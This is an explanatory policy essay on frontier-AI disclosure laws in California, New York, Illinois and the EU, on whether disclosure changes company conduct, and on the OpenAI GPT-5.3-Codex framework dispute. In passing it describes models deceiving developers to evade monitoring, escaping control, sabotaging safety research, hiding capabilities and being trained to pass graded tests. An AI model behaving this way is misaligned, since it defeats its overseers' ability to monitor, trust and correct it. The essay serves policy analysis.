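# What AI oversight bodies and disclosure duties need in order to work

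## What are these bodies and duties, and what would count as an effect?

AI oversight bodies are institutions outside the companies that build AI. They receive, check or act on information about a company's models or conduct. Disclosure duties are legal obligations on the companies to publish information or report it to an authority. Both are recent. The United Kingdom set up the first government institute for testing advanced AI models in November 2023, the European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois followed with their own statutes in 2025 and 2026.

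The new laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. These models can write software, answer questions in biology and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Lawmakers are mainly concerned with rare and very large harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or a developer losing control of its model. Several developers published safety frameworks, which are written plans for assessing and limiting such risks, before any law required them to. The new laws make publishing them mandatory. Whether the laws change how developers behave depends on whether the documents are true, who reads them, and what happens to a company that breaks its commitments.

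### The four laws

California was the first American state to act. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting both the original training and any later modification. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers.

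A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does in response, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. With each new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

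The statute defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

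Every frontier developer, large or not, must report critical safety incidents, and the Act recognises four sorts:

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output) that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
- loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception, outside a test designed to provoke it, to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

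Writers dispute whether this list captures the events that matter. The developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adopts California's definitions almost word for word. The governor signed its final form on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act shortens the ordinary reporting period to 72 hours, starting when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. It also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contact persons.

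Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires an annual audit by an independent third party. Neither of the other states requires one, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). An earlier version of California's bill, whose digest appears in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required audits from 2030, but the legislature removed the provision.

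The European Union's AI Act places basic documentation duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, including a public summary of the training content. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a status the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate and secure them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, makes the duties more specific. Its signatories send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model.

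| Law | Who falls under it | What they owe | To whom | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework; transparency reports; summaries of internal-use risk; incident reports in 15 days (24 hours if life is in imminent danger) | Framework and transparency reports to the public; summaries and incidents to the Office of Emergency Services; urgent incidents to any appropriate authority | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
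| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds; models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | As in California, but incident reports in 72 hours (24 if urgent); disclosure statement every two years | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services; urgent incidents to any appropriate authority | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for disclosure-statement failures | 1 January 2027 |
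| Illinois, SB 315 | Same thresholds | As in New York, plus an annual independent audit; disclosure statement every year | The public; the state emergency management agency; the Attorney General; urgent incidents to any appropriate authority | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for disclosure-statement failures | Disclosure statement 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |
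| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | All providers on the EU market; heavier duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Technical documentation, copyright policy, training summary; for systemic risk also evaluation, mitigation, security and incident reports | The AI Office; national authorities; companies that build on the model; the public | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties 2 August 2025; fines 2 August 2026; older models have until 2 August 2027 |

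The start date for incident reporting in Illinois is unsettled. The National Law Review gives it as 1 January 2028. But the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets no separate date for that section, so reporting would begin on the law's general start date, a year earlier.

All three U.S. states require every frontier developer to publish a basic transparency report and to report incidents, but their million-dollar penalties apply only to *large* frontier developers. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue that concealed a critical safety incident would break the law but owe no penalty under these provisions.

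The ceilings also differ enormously relative to company size. California's maximum per violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer with exactly $500 million in revenue, and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. The EU's ceiling for a company with €20 billion in turnover would be €600 million, or 3%. A prosecutor can allege several violations at once, so the American figures don't cap the total penalty, but the difference in scale remains.

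The state laws make some promises enforceable. In all three states, a large developer faces a penalty if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Because the developer writes the framework itself, it can limit its exposure to this penalty by promising little. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

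### Who receives the information, and who can act on it

In the EU, one institution does both. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which has exclusive authority over the rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, require providers to reduce risks, restrict models or withdraw them from the market, and impose fines. The Office's staff and early actions may not fully match these powers.

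California splits the work between two offices. The Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, collects incident reports and the summaries of internal-use risk. It must review the incident reports that developers send, and it may forward them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, it must also publish an anonymised summary each year. The statute does not let it inspect or fine developers. Only the Attorney General, the state's chief legal officer, can seek the civil penalty, and only by bringing a case in court.

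SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It forbids retaliation against them for reporting serious dangers or breaches of the Act to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. These employees can sue over retaliation themselves, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes, although outsiders can't sue for the civil penalty.

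New York's new office sits within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. It has more powers than its Californian counterpart. It can write rules to implement the Act, consider further reporting requirements and charge its running costs to the large developers. It can also impose a small penalty without first going to court. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), it may, after notice and a hearing, fine a developer $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, for failing to file its disclosure statement or correct false information in it. No large developer may operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement, but this is closer to registration than licensing because the text sets no safety test for filing. The larger penalties are again for the Attorney General to pursue, and the New York State Senate's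 codified *Violations* (2026) rules out private lawsuits.

In Illinois, the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security shares responsibility for reviewing incident reports with the Attorney General. Only the Attorney General can sue for the main penalties. The independent auditor is a private firm that the developer chooses and pays. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the fee to the audit's result.

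Two of the best-known bodies have no power to compel developers. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency for measurement and standards. Both test models and do research, and both depend on voluntary agreements for access to a developer's unreleased systems. The US government review of new frontier models that President Trump created by executive order in June 2026 is also voluntary, according to Latham & Watkins. Bodies like these two may well understand a model better than any state attorney general does, but they can't fine anyone.

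### From a duty in law to a change in conduct

Legal power is only one part of what has to go right. Between a statute and a safer company lies a causal chain, and it's useful to break it into six steps:

1. A duty exists that applies to the developer and to the matter in question.
2. The developer complies by publishing or filing what it owes.
3. The report is true and complete.
4. Someone who is able to act on the report understands it.
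5. That party can impose a cost on the developer.
6. The developer changes its conduct.

The party in steps 4 and 5 may be a regulator, but it may also be a customer, investor, insurer, journalist or legislature. The cost may be a fine or a lost contract.

Under California's law, it is a critical safety incident if a model in ordinary use deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The developer has to notice what happened, recognise that it fits the definition and report it within 15 days. On the state's form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and says whether the model was in internal use. A report could cover all four points accurately and still leave out most of what an engineer would want to know. Someone at the Office of Emergency Services then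 has to work out what the statement implies.

The fifth step is difficult here. SB 53 penalises a failure to report, a false statement, a missing document or a breach of the developer's own framework, but not the incident itself. If the developer reports honestly and has kept to its framework, the Attorney General has no grounds to sue under the Act. Customers and the press cannot easily apply pressure either, because the Act exempts incident reports from California's public records law and the annual summary leaves out names. The remaining pressure comes from the legislature, the governor or another agency, if the report reaches them. Confidentiality is reasonable, since a detailed report could help an attacker, but a confidential filing has fewer ways to complete step 5 than a published framework, which anyone can read and criticise.

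Failures along the chain compound. Suppose that each step succeeds four times in five, given that the steps before it have succeeded. The chance that all six succeed is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26,

or about 26%. The figures are illustrative; nobody has measured these probabilities for any AI law. The arithmetic doesn't need the steps to be independent of one another, because each figure is already conditional on the earlier steps. Even at nine times in ten per step, the whole chain would succeed only about 53% of the time.

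The same calculation shows that improving the weakest step helps most. A heavier fine, for example, does very little for a regulator that can't tell a good report from a bad one. If five steps each have a 0.8 chance of success and the sixth has a 0.2 chance, perhaps because the authority has nobody who can read a technical report, the whole chain succeeds less than 7% of the time. Perfecting one of the five good steps raises this to about 8%, while raising the weak step from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles it to 13%.

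Repeated filings help less than one might hope. If a developer files every quarter and each filing has an independent 26% chance of making it through the chain, the chance of at least one success in a year is 70%. But the filings are unlikely to be independent, because an authority with no engineer on its staff in March probably has none in June.

The chain leaves out the possibility that a developer may change course early because it expects to have to report. It might run a further test or hold back a model to avoid publishing an embarrassing result, in which case steps 2 to 5 never take place. This would be a real effect of the duty, but hard to observe from outside. It still depends on the later steps being credible, since a company that expects nobody to read its report has little reason to worry about what the report will say.

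### Three results that people confuse

People who say that a disclosure law "works" may mean that developers comply on paper, that someone outside the company is better informed, or that the risk is lower.

Compliance on paper is the easiest effect to observe. The basic transparency report that SB 53 requires of every frontier developer contains seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, its languages, its types of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A developer can supply all seven on time without disclosing anything about the model's dangers. The summaries that large developers add are more promising, but a developer can publish one on time and still omit the result that matters.

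Better information means that someone outside the company learns something true and relevant. This appears to be the main aim of SB 53's designers. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer and colleagues (2026) describe the law as a way out of a dilemma in which regulating too early can entrench bad rules and waiting can leave society exposed. The law is supposed to generate evidence about AI risks that later policy can draw on. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study for the American Enterprise Institute, similarly calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. By this standard, SB 53 could succeed without making any model safer in its first years, provided that legislators learned something and used it.

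The public presumably cares about lower risk, but that is by far the hardest effect to show. The catastrophes covered by the statutes are so rare that a year without an incident that kills more than 50 people is likely with or without the law, so such a year is weak evidence that the law reduced risk. Researchers have to look for intermediate changes, such as a delayed release, an added safeguard or a cancelled project, and then ask whether the duty caused them.

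Even when companies comply fully, information and risk may not improve together. Risk may rise despite better information if models become more dangerous faster than anyone responds to the reports. It may also fall without outsiders learning anything, as when a company quietly drops a project.

Any claim of an effect also needs a baseline. California's legislature found that the major developers had already "voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks". If a company published a framework in 2024 and a similar one in 2026, the law may have changed only the consequences of violating the framework. For the same reason, the third state law, Illinois's SB 315, probably adds less than the first. Latham & Watkins expect developers that already comply with the California and New York laws to need only modest adjustments for Illinois, apart from the audit.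 An evaluation of SB 315 should therefore focus on what the audit changes, since developers would have published most of the rest anyway.

### Necessary, sufficient and helpful

Much of the disagreement about oversight is about what it needs in order to work, and writers often claim more than their evidence supports. A condition is *necessary* if the effect can't occur without it, *sufficient* if the effect always occurs when it is present, and *helpful* if it makes the effect more likely or larger but isn't necessary.

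Each of the six steps is necessary for that particular chain to finish, because if any one has a probability of zero, the product is zero. None is sufficient, because the other five can still fail. A large fine is helpful but not necessary. Step 5 requires some cost, and losing a government contract might hurt a developer more than a million-dollar penalty. So a cost may be necessary, but a fine is not. Similarly, an auditor, an inspector or a whistleblower might each expose a false report in step 3, so no particular one of them is necessary.

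The three kinds of claim also need different evidence. One clear case where a duty changed conduct without a given condition refutes the claim that the condition is necessary, and one case where the condition was present but conduct didn't change refutes the claim that it is sufficient. Neither case refutes the claim that the condition helps. Testing that claim requires comparing many cases with and without the condition. AI cases are few and recent, so most of the evidence has to come from older fields of regulation.

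A *precondition* here is a circumstance without which an oversight body or a disclosure duty has no effect, or much less. The term is deliberately broader than "necessary condition" because lawmakers have reason to worry about losing most of the effect as well as all of it. The definition leaves open whether one safeguard can stand in for another, which probably depends on the type of result wanted. A state with a weak regulator but a free press and active courts may get results that the regulator alone could not produce. However, a newspaper can inform the public about a model without being able to make its developer withdraw it.

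## When does publishing information change what companies do?

The AI laws rely on mandatory disclosure, which is an old policy tool. The United States has required listed companies to publish their accounts since the 1930s, and legislators have since added duties covering factory pollution, packaged food, mortgages, tap water and deaths in surgery. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) compared 18 such policies, 15 of them American and three international. They began as sceptics but concluded that some of the policies were costly failures and others clearly worked. They thought the difference was whether people used the information in decisions they were making anyway.

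### How disclosure is supposed to work

Fung and colleagues describe a loop between *disclosers*, the organisations that must publish, and *users*, the people who receive the information. A company publishes a fact. Users take it in and change a choice, such as where to eat or which shares to buy. The company notices that people are behaving differently, works out why, and changes its product or practice. The policy succeeds only if that last change serves the law's purpose. If shoppers read a nutrition label and switch to biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat, the label has changed behaviour without reducing heart disease.

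Users act on information if it helps them get something they want, reaches them when and where they decide, and makes sense to them. Restaurant grades in Los Angeles County do well on all three, because a diner sees an A, B or C in the window before going in. The American rules on hazardous chemicals at work do badly, because they require employers to post technical data sheets, of which workers in one study understood only about 60%. Even a worker who understands a sheet may have no other job to go to.

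Companies can also fail to respond to users, for similar reasons. Managers respond if a change in users' behaviour affects something they care about and they can tell what caused it. A hospital that loses patients can't easily tell whether they left because of its published death rates or because of their insurance. Managers may also act before anyone reacts, to protect their reputation.

Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006), in *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, make the strong version of this claim. They argue that disclosure works *only* when the information enters the routine decisions of both users and disclosers. *Full Disclosure* tests the idea on eight American policies that other researchers had already evaluated. Its ratings were:

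| Policy | Use in users' decisions | Use in disclosers' decisions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | High | High | Highly effective |
| Los Angeles restaurant grades | High | High | Highly effective |
| Mortgage lending by race, sex and income | Moderate to high, mainly through community groups | Low day to day, high around mergers | Highly effective |
| Nutrition labels | High for some shoppers, low for others | Moderate | Moderately effective |
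| Factories' toxic releases | Low | Low to moderate | Moderately effective |
| Workplace chemicals | Low for workers, moderate for manufacturers choosing suppliers | Low towards workers, moderate towards customers | Moderately effective |
| Heart-surgery death rates in New York and Pennsylvania | Low | Low to moderate | Ineffective |
| Notice of plant closures | Low | Low | Ineffective |

The mortgage policy worked even though few borrowers look up a bank's lending record. Community groups checked these records for them, and federal regulators considered a bank's lending when it asked permission to merge. Banks tended to improve their lending before they applied. The closure policy failed because employers had to give only 60 days' notice, and by then they had long since made the decision and nobody could change it.

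The toxic release policy fits the theory less well. Hardly any home buyers or residents used the figures, yet Fung and colleagues still judged the policy moderately effective. Bad publicity and pressure from regulators explain part of this. Another part may have come from within the companies, because the law made chief executives sign their companies' reports, and some said this made them pay attention to their total toxic pollution for the first time. So use by the public looks helpful rather than necessary. The test is also weakened because the same people rated both how much the information was used and how well the policy worked. The match between the two ratings would be more convincing if they had made their predictions without knowing the results.

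Companies can also improve the published number without improving what it measures. Some factories cut their reported pollution by changing how they estimated it, and some surgeons reportedly avoided the sickest patients. People who use the numbers can also misread them. Journalists ranked factories by pounds of chemicals released, as if all chemicals were equally dangerous.

### What the tests found

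The most admired evidence for disclosure came from restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles. The county introduced grade cards in 1998, when only about a quarter of restaurants had hygiene good enough for an A. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie found that inspection scores then rose, customers began to respond to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%. They compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. They also compared foodborne illness with other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, which cleaner kitchens shouldn't affect. Simon, Leslie and colleagues later estimated the fall at 13.1%. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide went on to adopt grading, and the illness result came up in most of the debates about it.

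The illness result has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data to 1983–2009 and added laboratory-confirmed illnesses. They found that a large salmonella outbreak, apparently caused mainly by contamination at a single egg ranch, had hit Southern California before grading began. As the outbreak faded, illness fell across the region, including in counties that did not change their restaurant grading. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and about 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

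Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test, applying Jin and Leslie's model to the other southern counties as if these had introduced grading in 1998. They found an apparent effect of about the same size. They also found that the model left out a needed term that would have let foodborne illness follow its own trend in the comparison counties. When they added this term and compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, the effect disappeared. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness had fallen by about 17% in both places.

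In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their original conclusion but accepted that the decline is pronounced only when Los Angeles is compared with central and northern California, and is not significant when it is compared with the rest of southern California. Their health result could still hold if grading in Los Angeles had also improved kitchens in neighbouring counties. Ho and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found no significant ones, so the outbreak seems the better explanation for the decline.

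Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and customer demand, and nobody in this exchange overturned them. The Los Angeles case is therefore still some evidence that publication changed what restaurants did, at least during inspections, but it is no longer good evidence that fewer people fell ill.

Grading looks weaker in other cities. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho studied inspections in ten jurisdictions. Almost every restaurant in San Diego received an A, so diners learned little from the grade. In New York, inspectors' standards varied so much that a good score did little to predict how clean a kitchen would be later, and the grading system drew inspectors away from more serious hazards.

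A study of drinking water gives better evidence for disclosure. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead followed 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003, a period when a federal law began to require annual reports to customers on contaminants and violations. Larger suppliers had to mail the report to every customer, while small ones could use less direct methods. Bennear and Olmstead estimated that the mailed reports reduced suppliers' total violations by 30% to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

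Households can't switch to another water company, so this result suggests that disclosure can work even when customers have no choice of supplier. If customers had any influence, it came through complaints, local politics or managers' fear of embarrassment. The outcome measured also reflected conduct more closely than a restaurant's grade does, though still imperfectly. In later work with Katrina Jessoe, Bennear and Olmstead found that some Massachusetts suppliers had avoided violations by taking extra samples, which lowered the share of bad ones.

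The Brazilian evidence concerns politicians rather than companies, but it separates the effect of publishing a fact from the effect of getting people to hear it. In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities by lottery and auditing how they spent federal money. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan compared municipalities audited before the 2004 elections with those audited afterwards, matching them on the amount of corruption found. Because the lottery set the timing, otherwise similar towns differed in whether voters could learn of the corruption before they voted. Where an audit had revealed two violations, publication cut the mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points, and by about 11 points in towns with a local radio station. Radio also helped mayors whose audits were clean.

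Even if voters remove a corrupt mayor, the next one may steal just as much. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), Ferraz and Finan, now working with Eric Avis, found that a past audit reduced later corruption by about 8%. They attributed most of the reduction to fear of legal action rather than to voters, so publicity alone might have achieved much less.

*Transparency Is Not Enough* (2010), by Catharina Lindstedt and Daniel Naurin, compared countries and reached a similar conclusion. More open countries had less corruption only if people could receive the information and punish officials for what it revealed. The first condition depended on education and newspaper circulation, and the second on free and fair elections. Openness also did less to reduce corruption when officials controlled the release of information than when an independent source, such as a free press, revealed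 it. That finding raises a concern about AI laws under which developers write their own reports. Countries with high literacy and fair elections differ from others in many ways, so this comparison can't establish cause as firmly as Brazil's lottery can.

### The case that mandated disclosure usually fails

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made the best-known case against disclosure duties in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011). They argue that a mandate works only if legislators choose the right information, companies present it clearly, and recipients read, understand and use it, and that each of these is difficult. Most people don't want to study a long form before every loan or operation, and each new disclosure competes with all the others for their attention. Legislators keep passing disclosure laws because they cost the government little and few people object.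 These laws may take the place of rules that would have protected people better.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider treated restaurant grading as a rare exception to their case against mandated disclosure, which was reasonable on the evidence available in 2011. That exception has looked weaker since the 2019 reanalysis, and this strengthens their case. The Massachusetts water study is evidence against their case.

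*Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, one of several replies, objects to how they judge success. It distinguishes disclosures with a *static* aim, which should help people choose better among existing products, from those with a *dynamic* aim, which should lead companies to offer better products. Most Massachusetts households may never have read their water report closely, so it may have failed to educate them, but violations still fell. I think the reply is right on one important point, which is that evidence that ordinary people ignore a document does not show that it has no effect.

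*Disclosure as Distribution* replies that if the purpose is to respect people's right to know, a mandate succeeds as soon as they have the information, whatever they do with it. That may justify telling patients about the risks of an operation, but it gives no reason to expect safer AI models. The wider argument over disclosure continues in securities law, where the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed in May 2026 to let companies report twice a year instead of quarterly and to rescind climate disclosure rules it had adopted two years earlier. A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2026) attributes at least some of this backlash to misconceptions about what disclosure does and what it costs.

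The complaint that disclosures overload consumers matters less for frontier AI, since the main readers are specialists. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's other objections apply in full. Legislators may ask for the wrong facts, developers can describe their tests accurately but unhelpfully, and legislators may feel that they have dealt with the problem once they have passed a transparency law.

### Who reads what frontier developers publish

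Besides its safety framework, a developer usually publishes a *system card* with each major model. The card describes the tests the developer ran, the results and the safeguards it added, and it can also serve as the transparency report that SB 53 requires. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) expected greater transparency to inform consumers, the public and future policymakers. But system cards can run to more than a hundred pages, and few consumers will read them. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) want disclosure rules to serve journalists, academics and nonprofits who can explain what companies disclose to everyone else.

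Officials can do the most with these documents. An attorney general can compare a framework with the developer's conduct and sue over a broken commitment, a government buyer can refuse a contract, and the EU's AI Office can demand changes to a model. But the American state laws have no equivalent of a bank merger review, in which a company needs an official's permission and its published record counts towards the decision. Legislators could give disclosure that kind of force by tying it to something developers need from the government, such as a contract.

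Investors can sell their shares, refuse to invest more or press the board for changes, but their interests may not match the public's. Suppose a system card reports that a model is very good at finding flaws in software. Investors may see a valuable product in a capability that safety researchers consider dangerous, so disclosing it could make it easier for the developer to raise money.

Insurers have a more direct interest in avoiding losses. They could charge more, exclude certain harms or insist on a particular safeguard before offering cover. To set a price, they need to know how often accidents happen and what they cost, but frameworks and system cards don't include this information. Insurers can influence only developers that want insurance, and SB 53 doesn't require developers to buy it.

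Rival developers are probably the most expert readers outside government. They can copy a good test or safeguard that another company publishes. They may also raise their own standards if they see competitors promising more, or lower them if they see competitors doing less. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

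Watchdog groups and journalists have no formal power over a developer, but they can notice a broken promise and alert people who do. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report on its safety tests. Several weeks later, after public criticism, it published a report that some experts found thin. Outside pressure led Google to publish the report, but nothing in the episode shows that Google changed the model or its safeguards.

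Timing limits how much any of these readers can influence. A system card published on release day comes after the developer has made its decision, as a plant closure notice does. Readers can still influence the next model or persuade the developer to add safeguards to this one. A framework gives them a better chance to influence decisions, because the developer publishes it before having to apply it. Timing matters less if a developer changes what it does because it expects to have to publish.

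Fung and colleagues found that simple ratings work when experts agree and users want similar things, but can confuse people when knowledge is changing quickly or in dispute. AI safety testing fits the second description, so giving each model a simple safety grade, like a restaurant's, could confuse people. In a 2005 Stanford GSB article, Leslie, who co-wrote the restaurant study, warned that health insurers might chase the best grade even if its criteria were wrong for them. An AI developer could do the same by training a model to pass the graded tests.

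### Has publication changed AI developers' conduct?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures developers' openness, not their safety. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company out of 100 on what it discloses about its data, computing power, models and their use. The average score was 37 in the first edition (October 2023) and rose to 58 in the second (May 2024), after the researchers asked companies to supply information directly. It fell to 40 in the third (December 2025), in which IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

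The rise in 2024 suggests that a public ranking and a direct request can together lead companies to disclose more. The later fall is harder to interpret because the researchers had changed their criteria and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Even so, the low average suggests that concern for reputation alone doesn't keep developers open, which supports making disclosure compulsory. The index doesn't measure whether more open companies build safer models.

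SB 53 has been in force only since January 2026, and there seems to be no study yet that isolates its effect on what developers do. Bennear and Olmstead compared 517 water suppliers whose duties depended on a size threshold. A similar study of SB 53 would be hard to carry out because only a handful of developers fall on either side of its threshold, and the larger ones differ from the smaller ones in almost every other way.

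A more practical approach is to follow individual decisions, using the framework changes that large developers must publish. Researchers could record which commitments outsiders criticised, whether the developer then changed them, and whether its next system card shows a new test or safeguard. The best evidence would be internal documents showing that managers delayed or altered a model because of what they would have to publish, but outsiders will rarely see those without a whistleblower, a lawsuit or an inspector.

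## What must developers be made to disclose?

A disclosure duty can fail because legislators required the wrong facts. Shen and colleagues at Stanford University examined this problem in laws on training data, the text, images and other material a model learns from. They describe three gaps. The *specification gap* is the difference between what a law is meant to achieve and what it makes companies disclose. The *enforcement gap* arises when companies don't completely and accurately disclose what the law requires. The *impact gap* remains if companies disclose everything truthfully but neither developers nor the public do anything differently.

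### From training data to safety

Shen and colleagues sort disclosures by whether the developer describes its data or gives others access to the data itself.

| Level | What the developer provides | A purpose it can serve |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | Size, sources, processing, whether the data include personal information | Learning whether a model used any personal data at all |
| 1b. Supply chain information | How and when it collected the data, licences, pay of data workers | Choosing products made with fairly paid labour |
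| 2a. Membership access | A yes or no on whether a particular document is in the data | Learning whether one's own work or personal data is in there |
| 2b. Subset access | A sample of the data | Judging whether the data represent a population |
| 2c. Full access | All the data from one or more stages of development | Checking the same thing thoroughly |

Suppose a woman wants to know whether a developer trained its model on her blog about an illness. AB 2013, California's separate law on training data, makes developers publish whether their datasets include personal information. The developer truthfully answers yes, but that doesn't tell her whether her blog was included. She needs membership access, a way to check whether a particular text is in the training data, and Shen and colleagues found no policy that requires it. She can't find out by questioning the model either, because a model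 can learn from a text without being able to repeat it.

Safety disclosures have almost the same specification gap. A reader of the risk summaries that SB 53 requires may learn that a developer tested whether its model could help make a biological weapon and found the result acceptable. To judge whether the developer tested hard enough, a specialist would also want to know how many attempts it made, which tools the model had and whether the developer had switched off the model's safeguards. The equivalent of data access would be access to the raw test records or the model itself, and SB 53 gives outsiders neither.

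An honest disclosure under AB 2013 can expose a developer to a copyright or privacy suit, while the penalty for staying silent is at most $2,500 per violation. Shen and colleagues conclude that a developer may therefore rationally stay silent. Reporting a safety incident carries a similar legal risk, but SB 53's penalties for concealment are far higher.

Outsiders can test a released model themselves, so they have some chance of catching a false statement about how it behaves, but they can hardly reconstruct its training data to check statements about that. They can't run these tests when the developer keeps the model to itself. Claims about safety also involve more judgement than claims about data. Whether a dataset contains a document is a question of fact (allowing for copies and paraphrases), but people can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model is safe enough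 to release.

### Holding a company to a plan it wrote itself

California's legislature left most of these judgements to the developers. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. For example, a framework must describe the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous, but the developer sets them. The developer may also redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

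A public dispute over one of these plans broke out within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework required special safeguards to prevent such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true capabilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

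OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card, where it had written that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability but said it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on proxy tests. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found nothing ambiguous in the documents.

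No official finding seems to have followed. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation, so the public has no authoritative reading of the disputed passage.

When a contract is ambiguous, courts often read it against the party that drafted it. SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks, so developers gain by writing vaguely if enforcers accept any reasonable reading. The law's good-faith exception would not settle a dispute over an ambiguous framework, because it covers false or misleading statements, not breaches of the framework. A judge would still have to decide what the framework required before finding a breach.

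A developer can also change its plan, and it has 30 days to publish and justify the change. It could drop a safeguard, release a model without it the next day and explain why three weeks later. It would have to publish a transparency report with the model, but the report would describe its compliance with the weakened plan.

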